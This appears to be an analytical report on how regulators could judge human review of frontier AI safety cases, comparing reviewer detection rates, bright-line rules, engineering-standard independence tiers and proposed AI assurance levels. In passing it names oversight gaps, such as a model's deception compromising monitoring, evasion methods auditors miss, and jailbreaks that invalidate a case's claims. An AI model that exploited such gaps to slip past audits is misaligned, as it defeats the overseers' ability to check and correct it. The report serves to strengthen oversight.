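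Tests that developers use as evidence can contain errors too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. An AI-assisted review first flagged errors, and after a human review Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. A reviewer who only checked that a developer had copied its FrontierMath score correctly would have missed these errors.

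### Evidence on safety arguments themselves

Nobody appears to have published a safety-case equivalent of the *BMJ* trials, in which researchers planted flaws and counted how many the reviewers found. The available research is mostly about practice. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who had an average of 16 years of experience in the field. Such interviews can explain how experts come to trust a case, but they can't measure how often that trust is justified.

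Reviewing a safety case seems to be at least as hard as reviewing a paper. Yu and colleagues describe reviewers who have to extract the argument from the documents before they can assess it, and authors who assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. These problems can lead to superficial reviews that focus on the case's presentation.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people read online news comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. Some of the comments contained logical fallacies. The labels biased people's judgments more than those of language models. News comments are much simpler than safety cases, and the participants weren't safety experts. Still, it would be sensible not to tell reviewers who or what wrote an argument until they have assessed it.

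### The arithmetic of a 40-item case

Without direct evidence, a simple calculation can show what the *BMJ* figure would imply. Suppose that two of the 40 items in M's case are flawed, and that a reviewer notices 30% of the flaws in the items they examine.

A reviewer who reads everything has a 70% chance of missing each of the two flaws. The chance of missing both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of finding at least one is 51%.

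If two of 40 items are flawed, a reviewer who reads ten chosen at random has a chance of (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%, of seeing neither flawed item. The chance of seeing exactly one is about 38%, and the chance of seeing both is about 6%. If the reviewer misses the flaw in a flawed item 70% of the time, the chance of finding nothing is 0.56 + (0.38 × 0.7) + (0.06 × 0.49), or about 86%. The reviewer therefore finds at least one flaw only about 14% of the time.

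If two people independently read the whole case, the chance that neither finds either flaw is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the pair finds at least one flaw 76% of the time.

| Review | Finds at least one flaw | Finds both flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, ten random items | 14% | 0.5% |
| One reader, all 40 items | 51% | 9% |
| Two independent readers, all 40 items | 76% | 26% |
| Three independent readers, all 40 items | 88% | 43% |

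If both flawed items are critical, the right-hand column is more worrying, because correcting only one would leave the main claim unsupported. However, a sensible reviewer who found one flaw would then look harder for others, and the table leaves out this effect.

The figures for two and three readers are too high, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of noticing half of all flaws, and nobody notices the other half because they rest on an assumption that every reader shares. Each reader still catches 30% of flaws on average, and one reader still has a 51% chance of finding at least one of the two flaws. But a second reader raises this chance only to 66%, instead of 76%. No number of readers could raise it above 75%, because there is a 25% chance that both flaws rest on the shared assumption.

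Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and found that two human reviewers made the same criticism only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. This is a good reason to add a second person, or one AI, before adding a second AI. However, low overlap could mean that reviewers miss different things, or it could equally mean that each found a small part of what there was to find.

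### What this implies for a review standard

None of these experiments measured how the number of errors found changes with reading time, so they cannot establish a minimum number of hours. They suggest that two hours is too few for a document as long as a safety case, and the DeepMind review took about 600 hours. Giving each reader more time may also help more than adding readers. If extra time and better access raised one reader's detection rate from 30% to 60%, that reader would find at least one flaw 84% of the time, more often than two hurried readers. Whether extra time would have this effect is unknown, and Khojah and colleagues' participants show that people can look longer without becoming more thorough. A rule on hours should at least come with a limit on how many cases one person reviews at once, given what happened to the reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study.

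A second reviewer should have different knowledge from the first, and the two should work separately until both have written down their findings. Comparing their lists then gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first reviewer finds six flaws, the second finds five, and two flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer has caught a third of what the first one found. If the second reviewer catches a third of all flaws, their five suggest a total of about 15. The pair has found nine, which leaves about six. The true total would be higher if the reviewers share assumptions that lead them to miss the same flaws.

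Random sampling is a poor way to choose which items to read. If both flaws were among M's 12 critical items, someone who read only those 12 would do as well as someone who read all 40. Random sampling does suit the grades on M's answers, but a reviewer who notices only 30% of wrong grades would need to recheck about 1,000 without finding an error to support the same conclusion as a reviewer who misses none and rechecks the 299 calculated earlier. Neither kind of sampling can reveal a danger that the case never mentions, so before opening the case, reviewers should list the dangers they would expect it to cover.

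A regulator could also measure its reviewers with planted errors, as the *BMJ* did. Someone outside the review would plant known flaws in the reviewers' copy, including a few deletions, and undo the changes before anyone approved the case. A reviewer who finds three out of ten planted flaws could plausibly have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so ranking individuals fairly would take many such tests. Pooled over dozens of reviews, the results could show whether a review process catches 30% of planted flaws or 80%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, though, because the person planting them has to think of them first.

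## Bright-line tests such as a signature or a fixed share checked

A regulator would need dozens of reviews with planted errors to learn how good a review process is. A bright-line test works on the first safety case that arrives, because it depends on one observable fact. Five such tests are worth considering, and the simplest clauses for them might read as follows:

| Test | Simple draft clause | Proof of compliance |
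|---|---|---|
| Signature | A named officer must sign the safety case before release. | The signed and dated page |
| Two people | Two people must separately verify each critical item. | Two log entries for each item |
| Fixed share | People must check every item (or at least 10% of items). | A list of items with the checkers' names |
| Minimum hours | Reviewers must spend at least 600 hours on the case. | Timesheets |
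| No AI-only checks | No critical item may rest on AI checks alone. | A record of who or what checked each item |

A developer could meet any of these clauses without anyone looking for a serious error. American engineering boards, American courts and the EU have rules similar to three of these clauses, and those rules suggest better wording.

### A named person signs

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on final plans and then answers for their contents. To seal the plans properly, the engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' definition, the engineer must be active in the project from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. According to training slides from North Carolina's transportation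 department, an engineer in that state must also have the authority to reject work, keep the records and be able to answer questions about the decisions. If anyone challenges the seal, the engineer has to prove all this.

Hawaii's rules define "plan stamping" as sealing a document that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised, and class it as misconduct (Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, *Notice Regarding Plan Stamping*, 2025). Plan stamping is dangerous because other people rely on the seal instead of redoing the work.

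On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The Missouri Court of Appeals, in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), explained what went wrong. Daniel Duncan was in charge of the structural work, and Jack Gillum, the president of his firm, sealed the drawings. The steel fabricator understood from the drawings that Duncan had designed the connections holding up the walkways, but Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to design them. The fabricator then proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Duncan approved the change without the necessary calculations. These connections would have been critical items in a safety case, because if one failed, no other part would carry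 its load.

Gillum sealed a key drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. The state board revoked both men's certificates and the firm's, and the court upheld the decision.

The engineers also had a second chance to find the problem. After poor workmanship caused the atrium roof to collapse during construction, the owner paid the firm to recheck the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported in writing that it had checked the suspended bridges and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

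The seal made it easy to establish who answered for the drawings, but it was much harder to decide how badly Gillum had behaved. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that the seal made the engineer of record responsible for the entire structural design, and recommended expelling Gillum. The society's board found him "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years (ASCE, 2007). A rule for safety cases could avoid some of this disagreement by stating what the signature attests.

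New York does this for engineers who seal other people's plans. They must write a thorough evaluation of the plans and keep it for six years. Thomas Reilly sealed two sets of renovation drawings but wrote only one evaluation, dated a week before the earlier set. The state fined him $1,000 and put him on probation for a year, and a court upheld the decision in 1998, according to FindLaw's *Thomas D. Reilly, Petitioner, v. Board of Regents*. The state didn't have to show that the building was unsafe, because the charge concerned the missing paperwork.

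A similar clause for safety cases might read: "Before release, the approver must sign a dated statement listing the critical items they examined, what they compared each one with, and what they could not verify." The manager who signed M's case after reading a one-page summary would then have to admit that or lie. A language model could write the statement, so the regulator should also be free to question the approver about it, as in North Carolina.

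Strict rules about seals can also penalise engineers who did review the work. Bruce Bird, a Missouri engineer, took over an architect's unsealed plans, did the structural calculations, revised the roof and sealed the result. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard, but the state board suspended his licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect. The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), reversed the decision and held that the law did not require an engineer to supervise another licensed professional. The court suggested that the supervision requirement was meant for unlicensed staff such as draftsmen. An AI system has no licence either, so the ruling would be of limited help to an engineer who sealed AI-made plans after reviewing them.

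No single person could be in responsible charge of everything in M's case, which draws on biology, statistics and software. North Carolina allows several professionals to certify one piece of work if each notes under their seal which part they are certifying. M's developer could do the same, with a biologist signing for the regraded answers and a statistician for the sample. Someone must still sign for the whole, because serious errors can lie in how the parts fit together. The Hyatt's engineer of record argued that each person in the design process was responsible only for their own part, but the ASCE committee was rightly unpersuaded.

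NSPE's definition would also rule out anyone who first sees the safety case when it is finished, as most outside reviewers do. Someone who has directed the work from the start can't be independent of it, so a rule-maker who wants both direction and independence needs to require at least two people.

### Two people verify separately

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on CCTV with a database without the people's active involvement. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that people actively step in front of, and the Commission's example is a face scanner controlling entry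 to a stadium. EU or national law can also lift the requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do most harm.

The obligation applies from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so there is no record yet of how well it works. The Act's explanatory notes already show its weak point. Both people can come from the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be sufficient proof, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*. If an operator and a colleague each clicked "confirm", the log would record both confirmations but not whether the colleague had looked at the face or only at the operator's answer.

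A clause for M could be tighter: "Two people, at least one of whom had no part in producing the item, must each record a verdict on every critical item before seeing the other's." Software can hide the first verdict until the second person has entered theirs. A review by two people who shared a blind spot would still pass. A careful review by the only available biologist qualified to judge an item would wrongly fail, and the developer might respond by finding a second signatory who understood less.

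Two people can compare a pair of photographs in minutes, and the match is either right or wrong. Regrading M's answers is similar, so a two-person rule suits it well. A second verdict is less useful for judging the argument that a very low rate of dangerous answers is safe enough, unless both people must also give their reasons.

### Every item, or a fixed share

A rule that people must check every item encourages skimming, even though it sounds the safest of the five. A team that spent three months on M's 12 critical items would also fail this rule if it left two trivial ones unread.

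A fixed share has a different problem, which is that someone has to choose which items to check. Ten per cent of M's 40 items is four, and the developer would be tempted to pick easy ones. Even if the regulator chose them, the developer could pad the case with simple items so that most of the four were likely to be trivial.

Percentages also work badly for samples, because the error rate that a clean sample can rule out depends mainly on how many answers people recheck. Suppose the clause requires people to recheck 10% of AI-graded answers, and they find no mistakes:

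| Answers graded by AI | 10% share | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | Above about 7% |
| 4,000 | 400 | Above about 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | Above about 0.07% |

Under a fixed share, the developer that ran the fewest tests gets the lightest review and the weakest evidence. A fixed number avoids this: "A person other than the author must check every critical item. People must also regrade at least 299 AI-graded answers, which the regulator selects at random after the grading is complete." The 299 comes from the earlier calculation for an error rate of 1%, and a stricter limit would need more. Selecting the answers after grading prevents the developer from taking special care over the ones people will check.

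Proof of compliance should include the regraded answers themselves, because a list of 299 answers with names beside them would look the same whether or not anyone had read them.

### A minimum number of hours

The 600 hours in the draft clause has no better basis than the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, which took roughly that long. METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI found real vulnerabilities in less than half that time, but it would have failed the test.

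Hours are also easy to pad. A developer could reach 600 hours without falsifying timesheets by counting meetings or assigning its most junior staff. Experts who work quickly would have to fill the remaining time after finishing their review.

A speed limit might be more useful, such as a rule that no reviewer may confirm more than four critical items in a day (the number is illustrative). One reviewer would then need at least three days for M's 12 critical items, and timestamps in the review software would show whether the reviewer complied. Such a limit would stop someone from approving all 12 in ten minutes, but it couldn't ensure that a slower reviewer thought about each item.

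### No AI-only checks of critical items

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, imposed a rule of this kind on lawyers appearing before him, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. They had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language for accuracy against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The judge would strike filings from anyone without a certificate and hold lawyers responsible for whatever they signed, no matter who or what had drafted it.

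The order usefully specifies what the person must compare the text with, so a lawyer who asked a second chatbot whether the citations were real would not have complied. An equivalent clause for M would require people to check the grades against the original answers rather than against an AI's summary of them.

The certificate's timing is a weakness. In the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the lawyer certifies that AI-drafted language "will be checked". According to the court, another judge in the district, Matthew Kacsmaryk, requires the certificate with the notice of appearance, including from people who represent themselves. The certificate is therefore a promise made near the start of a case and doesn't show that anyone checked a particular brief.

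Other judges soon issued their own orders. A table in EDRM's *Judicial Orders* lists 2023 entries from Pennsylvania, Ohio and eastern Texas, as well as a proposed rule for the federal appeals court that covers Texas. But a later opinion from Starr's district, available on Justia, describes a "rash" of cases in which lawyers and self-represented litigants cited decisions that do not exist. By then a local rule required parties who had used generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page, and judges could ask which parts. This improves on the certificate in that it applies to a specific document, but it requires only disclosure.

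The opinion describes courts in general and doesn't compare those that require certificates with those that don't, so it can't show that certificates failed. It is still discouraging, because lawyers are already responsible for what they sign in federal court, and judges and opposing lawyers can expose an invented case by looking it up, yet some lawyers evidently signed without checking. Skipped checks would be harder to expose in M's safety case, because few of its readers could see the 4,000 answers.

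*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a related criticism of Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, whose wording seems to require a person in the decision process. A person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight. The paper argues that people who can monitor a system and intervene, without approving every decision, may protect the public better.

M's inventory showed that a clause like the draft one misses critical items that people wrote and nobody else read. It also passes a table that a person checked, even if the table depends on a faulty script written by AI. Better wording would be: "A person other than the author must check every critical item and trace it to raw records or to work that a person has already checked."

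A regulator who read even this version too literally could reject a sound review. A program can compare some facts, such as long version codes, more reliably than a person can, so for those the clause should let the person check the program instead.

### The case for bright lines

Bright-line tests take little work to apply. In Reilly's case, the main question was whether one evaluation could cover two sets of drawings. By contrast, deciding whether Duncan and Gillum had been grossly negligent took 27 days of hearings and a 442-page decision.

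Bright-line tests also make failures hard to argue away. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could later justify whatever it did as the best available option. If the test requires a signature, a developer with an unsigned case can't make that argument.

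This matters most when the failure is hard to prove. The AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, partly because showing that someone wrongly deferred to a machine requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. A regulator would struggle to prove that the AI grader had swayed one of M's biologists, but could easily prove that the software had displayed the AI's grade first. A rule-maker can therefore turn a vague duty to avoid bias into a bright-line rule about what reviewers see and when.

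A bright-line test also gives every developer the same answer, which they know in advance. Langer and colleagues note that uncertainty about compliance is a particular problem for small businesses with no compliance department. A small developer can plan to regrade 299 answers as easily as a large one can, even if the work takes a larger share of its resources.

These advantages depend on careful wording. The case against Bird took about five years, from the complaint in May 2003 to the final ruling in June 2008, largely because "immediate personal supervision" could be read in two ways. Langer and colleagues accept that checklists may create the appearance of compliance without effective oversight. They suggest adding an empirical test of the overseers where a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

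### When a rule demands more than people can do

The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. The person overseeing the system then becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for its bad design. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly, then hit and killed her. Uber settled with her family, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, was charged with negligent homicide.

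M's approver could end up in a similar position. If the signature meant "I have verified that this case contains no serious errors", anyone who signed many cases would almost certainly be wrong at some point, given how many errors expert reviewers miss.

The objection applies less strongly to reviewing documents than to supervising machines in real time. Htin's examples include pilots who stopped watching their instruments and had little time to recover. People reviewing a safety case can stop, reread a page and ask for help. But Htin also describes hospitals that use AI to find tumours from patterns too subtle for doctors to see, so doctors may be unable to verify the results. Reviewers would have the same difficulty with an AI-written safety argument that nobody could follow.

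One of Htin's replies is to redesign the task. A judge might have to enter their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score, and operators could train on the system's failures as well as its normal behaviour. M's reviewers could likewise practise on old safety cases with known flaws.

Htin would also move part of the burden to developers, who would have to show that people can oversee what they built. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised process for managing risk. This is fairer to the reviewer, because the developer decides what the reviewer can see. But it could also bring back empty compliance in another form, since a developer might follow every step on paper and learn little about its model.

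Drafters can avoid much of the problem by requiring reviewers to carry out specific checks instead of guaranteeing the result. A biologist can regrade 299 answers without seeing the AI's grades, and can prove it, but can't guarantee that all 4,000 grades are right. The form should also let reviewers answer "could not verify" for any item they are unable to check, and the developer may not rely on that item until someone has verified it. Reviewers can then comply honestly, and the developer has to explain the item better or claim less.

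## Tiered tests that ask for more independent review as stakes rise

A bright-line test sets the same minimum for every safety case. For example, a rule that people must regrade 299 answers applies equally to a model that plans menus and to one that might help someone grow anthrax. Engineering standards for industrial plants, aircraft and cars instead scale the review to the harm a failure could cause, mostly by requiring reviewers to be more independent of the author as the stakes rise.

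### A person, a department or an organisation

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, based on how reliably the function must work. Before anyone faces the hazard, an assessor must judge the system's safety and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The assessor has access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment.

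IEC (1997), the text of the first edition as of December 1997, sets the assessor's minimum independence in two tables. One goes by SIL and covers the design and building of the system. The other goes by the consequence of a failure and covers most other stages, from first concept to decommissioning. The entries in the two tables match, so one table can show both:

| Assessor | SIL 1, or minor injury | SIL 2, or serious permanent injury or one death | SIL 3, or several deaths | SIL 4, or very many deaths |
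|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended for novel or complex designs | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended for novel or complex designs | Highly recommended |

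The table's two middle columns leave a choice of assessor, and five things favour the more independent one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology and a lack of standard features. A developer can also use a less independent assessor than the table recommends if it records its reasons. The 2010 edition still leaves a choice between two options, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

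An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces an IEC explanation that a company may use its own staff if they are skilled in this work and separate, in management and resources, from the people responsible for the main development. A small company may have to hire an outsider even for an "independent person". A large AI developer could therefore meet the highest level of independence without using outside reviewers.

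### Aircraft and cars

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, mainly varies how many checks have to be independent. Software gets a level from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. The applicant should then satisfy every objective for that level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. For some objectives, the person who verifies an item must be someone who did not produce it (Ansys' *What is DO-178C*). Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for this work, gives these counts:

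| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. Moving software from level B to level A therefore changes who checks the work much more than what they check. The required independence is modest, though, since a close colleague of the person who did the work would qualify.

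The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says that a manufacturer needs an accepted safety case and, at the higher ASILs, a functional safety assessment by an assessor whose required independence also depends on the ASIL. According to 42how, the assessor considers the results of two other "confirmation measures". Confirmation reviews examine documents such as the safety plan, the safety analyses and the safety case itself. Audits check whether the company follows its planned processes. The compliance audit in Illinois resembles these audits, so a regulator who copied only the audit requirement would leave M's argument unread.

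### One machine, from hazard to reviewer

British nuclear and defence projects also use independent safety assessment, in which someone outside the project team examines the safety case. A format from the UK Ministry of Defence was even used in American mining. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted IEC 61508 for a US government institute. Its recommendations are voluntary and stop at SIL 3, but they are detailed enough to follow one system from start to finish.

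Suppose a manufacturer builds a remote-controlled machine for cutting coal:

1. Hazard: The machine might keep moving after the operator releases the control, and crush someone.
2. Tier: A failure that could cause life-threatening injury puts the stop function at SIL 3.
3. Reviewer: At SIL 3, Sammarco and Fries advise against relying on an independent person. They highly recommend an independent department or a third party.
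4. Early check: They also highly recommend a preliminary assessment before or during development, partly to catch a wrongly assigned SIL before it becomes expensive to fix.
5. Full assessment: The assessor goes through the safety file, watches selected tests and reports. The report lists the documents examined, down to their version numbers, any SILs without enough support and any action items. (This is the format that came from the Ministry of Defence.)
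6. Follow-up: Assessors return every six months.

The assessment covers one make and model for use at one mine. Step 2 determines nearly everything about the review. If the manufacturer had decided that the machine could only bruise someone, the stop function would be SIL 1, an independent person would be enough, and Sammarco and Fries would not recommend any particular schedule of return visits.

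### Assurance levels for frontier AI

The most detailed tiers for frontier AI come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI, and co-authors from many other organisations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time | Access | Independence | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
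|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | One organisation or small team that discloses conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Deeper access to the system, plus safety cases, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and several sources of revenue | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
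| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

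At AAL-1, M's auditors could attack the model themselves but would largely trust the developer's account of its own tests. At AAL-2, they would rerun a sample of those tests and have a fair chance of noticing that the grading script counted long answers as refusals. The last column of the table shows what Brundage and colleagues expect, not measured results. They also call their cost estimates very uncertain.

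In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Some past reviews don't fit any one level. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had enough time for AAL-1 but less access than that level provides. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but the limits on its access might rule that level out. A regulator who required AAL-2 would have to say how to treat a review that lasts long enough but has too little access.

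Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, would count the weakest part. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions, and its grade is the lowest score:

- Who controls the auditor? Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line 1, an outside organisation that the developer pays 2, and one that somebody else appoints and pays 3.
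- Does the auditor share components, such as an AI model, with the system under audit?
- Could someone have altered the evidence without detection?

Suppose M's developer pays an outside firm, whose biologists regrade the answers by hand from logs that the developer controls. The firm scores 2 for control. The biologists score 3 on the second question, because a person who redoes a check shares no components with the AI. The logs score only 1, so the whole audit gets a 1. To raise that grade, the developer would need better logs rather than a more independent firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that a high grade doesn't certify a system as safe, since a very independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions.

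Their mathematics also shows why a developer cannot reach a higher tier by adding AI reviewers. If the mistakes of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so a drafter who used the levels to define "human-verified" would still need to specify which items people must check.

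### Tiers tied to the developer's own thresholds

An AAL rates how much assurance an audit provides, not how dangerous a model is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Someone still has to decide which models need which level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but otherwise leave that decision open.

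Developers' capability thresholds are the obvious candidates for deciding how much independent review a safety case needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels, which ran from ASL-1 to ASL-5, with then-current models at ASL-2. At the lower levels, a developer may only need to argue that its model cannot cause serious harm. As models become more capable, developers are likely to need arguments that are harder to make, first that their controls would contain the model and later that the model is trustworthy.

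Crossing a threshold should therefore make the safety case harder to write, but it does much less to determine who reviews it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes the relevant commitments from three companies' frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with outsiders "when available and feasible". None of these commitments specifies how much time or access outsiders will get at any level of capability.

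A regulator could add what is missing. The following tiers for M's biological-weapons risk are invented:

| Result of M's capability tests | Who checks every critical item | AI-graded answers that people recheck | Minimum access and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the developer's threshold | Someone outside the project team | 299 | All raw results |
| Just below the threshold | A department with separate management | 299 | All raw results and the code that produced them |
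| At or above the threshold | An outside organisation that the regulator appoints | 2,995 | AAL-2 access for three months |

The two sample sizes are Tan's figures for error rates of 1% and 0.1%. The middle row accounts for the chance that a faulty test places a dangerous model just below the threshold.

### When nobody can estimate the harm

Tiers work best when engineers know roughly how bad a failure would be and how often to expect one. They can learn from years of accidents with mining machines, but a new model has no such record, and its worst outcomes have no obvious limit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. Every frontier model would then belong in the top tier.

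Testing cannot establish the likelihood either. Rapita's table associates level A with a failure rate of one in a billion or less. By Tan's formula, it would take about three billion tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that M gives a usable answer less than once in a billion attempts. M failed two of the 4,000 tests its developer ran.

In older industries, engineers certify complex software by following demanding development methods rather than measuring its failure rate directly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that even rigorous use of these methods will not adequately eliminate failures in machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Copying the independence table from IEC 61508 for AI would add independent reviewers without the engineering methods they were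 meant to assess.

Choosing a reviewer arguably takes much less precision than proving a system safe. The table in IEC 61508 that matches reviewer independence to the consequences of failure doesn't use likelihood. The standard also treats novelty and inexperience as reasons to choose a more independent reviewer, and a frontier model would meet most of its conditions for doing so.

Feakins and colleagues offer another reply, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It lets a regulator ask whether further precautions are worth their cost without multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite harm. The principle is more useful for deciding when a developer has done enough than for sorting models into tiers.

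Brundage and colleagues suggest a cruder measure that doesn't require estimating harm. The stricter level might apply to companies that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Outsiders could estimate that gap from public tests, but closeness to the frontier is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained specifically on virology might be dangerous even if it lagged years behind on general tests.

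If every frontier model ended up in the top tier, the scheme would amount to one strict bright line. It would be better to assign tiers to the claims inside the safety case, much as IEC 61508 assigns SILs to separate safety functions. The claim about M and biological weapons might then need review by an outside organisation, whereas a colleague could check the claim that M is rarely rude.

### When the developer chooses its own tier

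*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* observes that, without an agreed standard, frontier developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A developer has good reason to place its model in the lower tier, because an AAL-2 audit could cost two or three times as much as an AAL-1 audit and would involve handing over internal records.

Sammarco and Fries would have the assessor review the declared safety integrity level (SIL) before anything else. This helps, but the declared SIL also determines how independent the assessor has to be. A manufacturer that understates the danger gets a less independent assessor, who is then less likely to object. To avoid this, an assessor with the highest level of independence should check the tier, whichever one the developer declares. Reading one classification and its evidence takes far less work than reading a whole safety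 case.

How the assessor is appointed also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that risk-management standards refer to independent review but offer little guidance on how to secure genuine independence. Brundage and colleagues don't accept internal audit as independent, even though a separate internal body could satisfy IEC 61508. In one calculation from Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a company's own audit team, helped by a second AI agent and the provider's logs, reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends on assumed values, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, so it is an illustration, not a measured detection rate.

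Outside auditors can depend too heavily on one developer's fees. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit. They would rather move towards arrangements in which the developer doesn't pay the auditor directly.

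### When the model changes after the review

A mining machine changes little between inspections, but an AI developer may retrain its model, change the filters or connect new tools within weeks of a review. Users may also find new ways to draw out abilities the model already had. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days.

IEC 61508 requires developers to analyse how a change to a system would affect safety before they make it. If the change would affect safety, the system goes back to the appropriate stage of the process, and its safety integrity level (SIL) may change. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed materially. They admit that there is no agreement yet on what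 counts as a material change.

A regulator could start with changes that are easy to observe. For M, new weights, a new filter or a new tool could each trigger another review of the critical items that depend on it. This rule would require reviews after some harmless changes. It would also miss new jailbreaks, which don't change the system but can make false the claim in line 4 of the case that the testers used every attack method known to work.

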